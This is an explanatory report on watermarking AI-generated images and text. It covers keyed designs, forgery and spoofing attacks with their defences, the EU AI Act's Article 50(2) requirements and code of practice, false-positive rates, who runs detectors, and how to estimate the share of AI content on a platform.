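However, the comparison left out cropping, rotation and other changes of shape, which learned schemes are trained to survive. It also tested only whether a mark was present, whereas Video Seal can carry a 256-bit message. The results are a good argument for putting keys and simple geometry back into watermark design, but they don't show that a company could switch to Broken Arrows without losing anything.

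### Keyed designs and defences against forgery

Gesny and Giboulot, again without Furon, have since built a learned watermark with a secret key. In *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026), they argue that keyless systems have no security under Kerckhoffs's principle, because anyone with the watermarking program can learn to forge another user's mark. They found that, of the modern schemes they discuss, only Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image mentions security.

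Secure Neural Watermarking hides a list of 768 numbers in a picture. Its key is a secret rotation. The program applies this rotation to the user's code before hiding the result, and the detector reverses it. In the version tested, the hidden lists point evenly in all directions. In theory, an attacker therefore can't learn anything about the key by collecting more marked pictures and applying principal component analysis, the statistical method that drastically shortened the keys in Bas and Furon's simulations.

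On 1,000 photographs, the design could carry about 2.5 times as much information as Pixel Seal, a learned scheme from Meta with nearly the same network. It kept this advantage after ordinary edits and after attempts to erase the mark without access to the detector, but it distorted the images slightly more visibly. These results agree with the 2012 finding that a designer can improve security without giving up robustness.

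But the security proof covers only one way of estimating the key. It does not cover an attacker who fools the network without learning the key, as in the copying study. Gesny and Giboulot treat resistance to such attacks as a separate problem, adversarial robustness. An attacker with the key can put any user's mark on any picture, while a change that fools the network may work on only one picture. The distinction helps designers, but either attack can harm a person by putting a false mark on their authentic photograph.

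Forgers can also fake watermarks embedded in the random noise from which a generator starts. Andreas Müller and colleagues published such forgeries in 2025. They believe developers must fundamentally rethink these watermarks, according to the AlphaGalileo research news release *Semantic watermarks for AI image recognition can be easily manipulated*.

In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a defence called Tripwire-WM. It stores a coded summary of the picture's content in part of the starting noise that the watermark doesn't use. A forged picture then carries the summary of the picture the forger took the watermark from. Because that summary doesn't match the forged picture's content, the detector can reject the forgery and alert the owner, who would otherwise see it as just another unmarked picture.

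The team tested Tripwire-WM against forgers who had one marked picture and the owner's image model. It accepted none of the marks copied onto existing pictures, while SemBind, an earlier defence, accepted up to 55.0%. When the forger generated a new picture that carried the copied mark, Tripwire-WM accepted at most 1.8% and SemBind up to 46.2%. Tripwire-WM still accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures at a false-positive rate of one in a million. But the design requires a private detector, so it doesn't solve the public-detector problem.

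For text, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* that the provider pick one of several keys at random for each answer. The detector accepts a text only if it finds exactly one of them. A forger who learns from many answers picks up a mixture of marks, so the forged text tends to trigger several keys and be rejected. With four keys, the success rate for forging harmful text fell from as high as 87% to as low as 1%.

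The drop in forgery success to 1% was measured only on the attackers that the team tried, and the theoretical guarantee is much weaker. If each of four keys responds to a forged text independently and with the same probability $p$, the chance that exactly one responds, as a successful forgery requires, is $4p(1-p)^3$. This is highest when $p$ is 1/4, which gives the forger a 42% chance of success. Adding keys lowers this limit, but never below about 37%. The guarantee also assumes that the forger can't sort the answers by key. The tests allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, ten thousand times the rate in the Tripwire-WM tests.

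## What watermarks can do for the EU AI Act and similar rules

No watermark resists every informed attacker, but Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make the output detectable as AI-generated. Providers are the companies that put generative AI systems on the European market. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

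Furon quoted this passage in his 2024 talk, two years before it applied. On the same slide, he listed a White House executive order, Chinese measures on generative AI and a California bill, AB 3211, which called for "maximally indelible" watermarks. The European wording is more cautious. Researchers have removed learned watermarks so easily that a company can hardly promise an indelible one.

The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to a Q&A page on the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes.

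Two documents explain how to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, interpret the law. The voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out practical measures. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July. A company that doesn't sign has to convince national regulators that its own measures are good enough.

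Even if every provider complies, an unmarked file may come from an AI system. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) exempt computer code, image captions, messages that only machines read, and minor edits such as correcting grammar or colourising a black-and-white photograph. Summarising a text or replacing a face in a picture does require a mark.

### Four complementary tools

Furon ends his talk by listing four "complementary technical means": watermarking, forensics, metadata and similarity search. Similarity search compares a file with a database of fingerprints, which are short descriptions of known content that change little when someone crops or compresses the content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) covers all four tools but requires only two.

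For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, the code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. If a website strips the metadata, the watermark should remain. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and texts under 200 tokens need no watermark. Similarity search and logging (storing the output itself) are optional, and neither is sufficient alone. Forensics is also optional, and the experts who drafted the code did not consider forensics mature enough to meet the legal requirements. This fits Furon's objection that the error rate of forensics has no guarantee.

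The two required layers protect better against accidental loss than against forgery. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study funded by the Commission, Puccetti (2026) describes someone removing the signed metadata from a text and then changing the wording. The signature that would have exposed the change is gone, but the watermark still attributes the altered text to the AI company.

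Metadata can also mislead even when its signature is valid. In a companion study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, Fritz (2026) points out that the C2PA standard does not require anyone to verify the information in the record. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may have been false from the start. C2PA even accepts signatures made with expired or revoked certificates.

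Furon lists watermarking for "real and AI-generated" content, so he would mark authentic content as well. Article 50(2) doesn't require this, but it would help someone whose real photograph a forger has marked as AI-generated. Fritz describes work by the company Truepic and the chip maker Qualcomm on phones that sign a photograph when it is taken. A photographer with such a phone could use the signed original to dispute the false mark.

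### The law's four adjectives

The guidelines define each of the four adjectives in Article 50(2). Furon's slides predate these definitions, so the comparison below applies his criteria to the law and does not report his opinion of it.

| Requirement | Meaning in the guidelines | Nearest point in Furon's work |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The detector finds the provider's marks, and people can tell its AI output from other content | A high true-positive rate |
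| Reliable | Detection is accurate on unaltered content of many kinds | A low and provable false-positive rate |
| Robust | Detection stays accurate after ordinary edits and attacks | Robustness and security, which he separates |
| Interoperable | Different companies' marks and detectors work together | His question about who runs the detector |

The law's notion of reliability comes closest to Furon's main demand, but neither the guidelines' chapter on Article 50(2) nor the European Commission's code sets a maximum false-positive rate. The code requires providers to demonstrate "low error rates" on a variety of samples, including content without their mark, but gives no figure for "low" and no minimum number of test files. Its glossary defines the error rate as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated and warns that false positives can damage trust in a detector.

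A provider could therefore test about 300 unmarked files and find no false alarms, which would show with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below 1%. The code requires testing on content of different lengths and kinds, and as far as possible on data that developers haven't already used. But providers may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Regulators can ask for the documentation and access to the detector, while testing by independent experts is optional.

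A single legal limit on false positives might rule out text watermarks altogether if it were set to suit images, because a short text carries far less evidence than a photograph. The code could leave the limit open and still require each provider to publish its false-positive rate, along with the formula used to calculate it or the number of files tested, so that the public could tell a rate of one in a hundred from one in a million.

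Puccetti's study shows how far apart those two standards are. Puccetti notes that researchers on AI-generated text most often report detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, but that a provider with heavy traffic may want to wrongly flag fewer than one in a million human texts. Puccetti cites a 2023 paper by Fernandez and colleagues for the stricter figure. Neither figure is binding, because the Commission's technical studies give only their authors' views.

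### Turning adjectives into measurements

Different documents can use the same adjective for different tests. The guidelines include resistance to attack in robustness, while Puccetti treats the difficulty of forging a mark as part of reliability and counts false positives under effectiveness. A watermark that is easy to forge could therefore be "robust" by Puccetti's definitions but not by the guidelines'.

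Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, tried to match the law's four requirements to tests that researchers already run on text watermarks. These tests measure how well a detector finds the mark, how well the mark survives changes, and how much it harms the quality of the text. There was hardly any research on interoperability, one of the four requirements, so Souverain proposed dimensions for assessing it. No watermarking method met all four requirements.

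Existing tests also follow the field's conventions for false-positive rates. Souverain describes one detector that uses a 5% significance level, which would flag one human text in twenty, and a comparison of watermarks at a false-positive rate of 2%. Souverain presents the choice of threshold as partly moral, because it determines whether to accept more false accusations or more missed AI texts. Measurements can inform that choice, but someone still has to decide which error is worse for a student, a newspaper or a court.

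Puccetti and Furon also differ on what makes evidence strong. Puccetti's scale for the soundness of a method ranks experiments above theoretical guarantees, and extensive real-world use above both. An example in the study supports this ranking. Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved, under assumptions that seemed reasonable, that an attacker can remove any text watermark while preserving the text's meaning, but Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) found that watermarks could resist this attack in practice.

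Furon's preference for a calculated guarantee is easier to defend for false positives, because users rarely learn that a detector has wrongly flagged a text, and so even extensive use reveals few of these errors. But *Three Bricks* found that formulas can be wrong too, so a regulator would need both the formula and a large test of it.

### What the rules require against attackers

The guidelines explicitly include "adversarial attacks" in robustness, so a watermark that survives only cropping and compression isn't enough to comply. But the European Commission considers cost and the accepted state of the art, and doesn't require methods that are still experimental. If every available watermark is vulnerable to some attack, a provider can use one of them and still comply.

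The code sets stricter requirements for ordinary edits than for attacks. Signatories must ensure that detection survives a long list of edits, including screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and rescanning a picture. For attacks, they accept a general duty to maintain performance as far as is feasible, but the specific measure requires them only to assess resistance to copying, removal and similar threats. They also decide which threats are plausible, so a company could leave out an attacker who knows the method, although Kerckhoffs's principle is to start by assuming such an attacker.

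For text, greater robustness can make one kind of forgery easier. Suppose a chatbot correctly states the safe dose of a medicine, and someone changes only the number, making the answer dangerous. If the watermark survives small edits, the detector will still link the answer to the chatbot's company. Puccetti calls this spoofing. The forger needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the watermark, so better key security would not prevent it.

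The law also has little effect on the opponents whom Furon thinks watermarks can't stop, and the rules are lighter for open-source generators. The code encourages but doesn't require model makers to build the watermark into the model. For text models with downloadable weights, Puccetti suggests structural marking, which gives a weaker signal than an ordinary watermark. Souverain describes a method by Block and colleagues (2025) that marks the weights themselves by adding small random changes, which serve as the key.

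### Who runs the detector

On his closing slide, Furon asks who will run the detector and whether the public will have access to it. Under the code, each provider is responsible for its own detector but may use one from another company or share one with other providers. The public must be able to check any content it may see. Access to the detector is generally free, though smaller providers may charge heavy users.

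Because watermarks are less reliable in plain text, the provider may make an exception and restrict the detector to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators. This reduces the risk that a teacher or employer will treat a weak result as proof, but a student accused of using AI may then be unable to check the result independently.

Public access to image detectors brings back the problem of attackers who test one change after another. The code encourages limits on the number of requests, but also requires unlimited free access for the media, researchers, schools and civil society groups, which leaves many accounts to protect. The guidelines favor detectors that run on the user's own device, where the provider can't count the queries. Furon's work on substitute detectors addresses this conflict, but the rules don't mention such a compromise.

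Interoperability can also increase false positives. Puccetti proposes a central service that first checks for metadata and, if it finds none, sends the text to every participating provider's detector. If 20 detectors each had a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, about 18% of human-written texts would be flagged by at least one detector. If each rate were one in a million, the combined rate would be about one in 50,000.

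The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. One permitted solution is a signpost, a publicly readable mark that indicates which provider's detector to use. The code presents this as a way to avoid unnecessary computation. It would also avoid most of the extra false alarms, because a file would no longer go to every detector. But an attacker could also read the signpost and might be able to remove it or replace it with another company's.

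The user also needs to know how reliable a result is. The code requires the detector to indicate, where feasible, whether a result is based on metadata, a watermark or forensics, but it doesn't require a p-value or an error rate. Two positive watermark results could therefore look the same even if one had a false-positive rate ten thousand times higher than the other.

### After a watermark is compromised

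Furon fears that an attacker will break a widely used watermark. The provider could then introduce a new key or a new watermark, but it couldn't re-mark the pictures already in circulation.

The code makes this choice harder. A provider may retire a detector only if the replacement still recognises content that carries the old mark. This rule is sensible for routine updates, but after a successful forgery attack, the new detector would still accept forged copies of the old mark. If the provider stopped recognising that mark, it could no longer identify its genuine older output. It could instead warn users that the old mark is unreliable, but then the mark would not establish the origin of any picture that carries it.

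European law limits the harm from a false mark in one respect. Under the guidelines, a mark should not influence a decision on whether a piece of content is illegal. A court or platform must judge a defamatory or abusive image under the ordinary law, whether or not a detector flags it.

### Watermarks in commercial use

These questions now apply to widely used products. Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude in August 2026, and OpenAI's textGrain and Google's public SynthID Detector followed in October. By Furon's 2024 criteria, any of these would need more than a high detection rate on fresh output to serve as proof. Each company would also have to state its false-positive rate, explain how it obtained the rate, and test the mark against people trying to copy it. Furon has not made this judgement about these products himself.

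Souverain describes the text watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024 as a tournament among possible next tokens. Each token receives a pseudo-random score that depends on the recent text, the higher score wins each match, and the final winner becomes the next token. Repeated phrases can therefore produce the same scores again, so the detector has to avoid the mistake that the insect list exposed.

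### Measuring AI content across a population

A watermark can be useful even when it can't prove the origin of a single text. A regulator may want to know what share of the posts on a platform comes from AI, without accusing any author. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks such as disinformation, and the European Commission expects machine-readable marks to help them.

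Let $q$ be the share of texts that the detector flags, $f$ its false-positive rate and $t$ its true-positive rate. The share of marked texts is then

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

Suppose a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 80% flags 17,900 out of a million posts. The formula gives a marked share of 1%, or 10,000 posts, with a sampling error of about 0.03 percentage points. Yet 9,900 of the flagged posts, more than half, are false alarms. The detector would be too unreliable for accusing individual authors but good enough to track changes in the marked share.

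This argument weakens Furon's case for a very low false-positive rate, but not his case for knowing what the rate is. If the true rate in the example were 1.5% instead of 1%, the detector would flag more posts and the formula would put the marked share at 1.6% instead of the actual 1%. The estimate also depends on the true-positive rate, and would fall to about 0.5% if people edited their texts so heavily that the detector caught only 40% of the marked ones. Even an accurate estimate would cover only the models whose marks the detector can read, so the total amount of AI content could be much higher.
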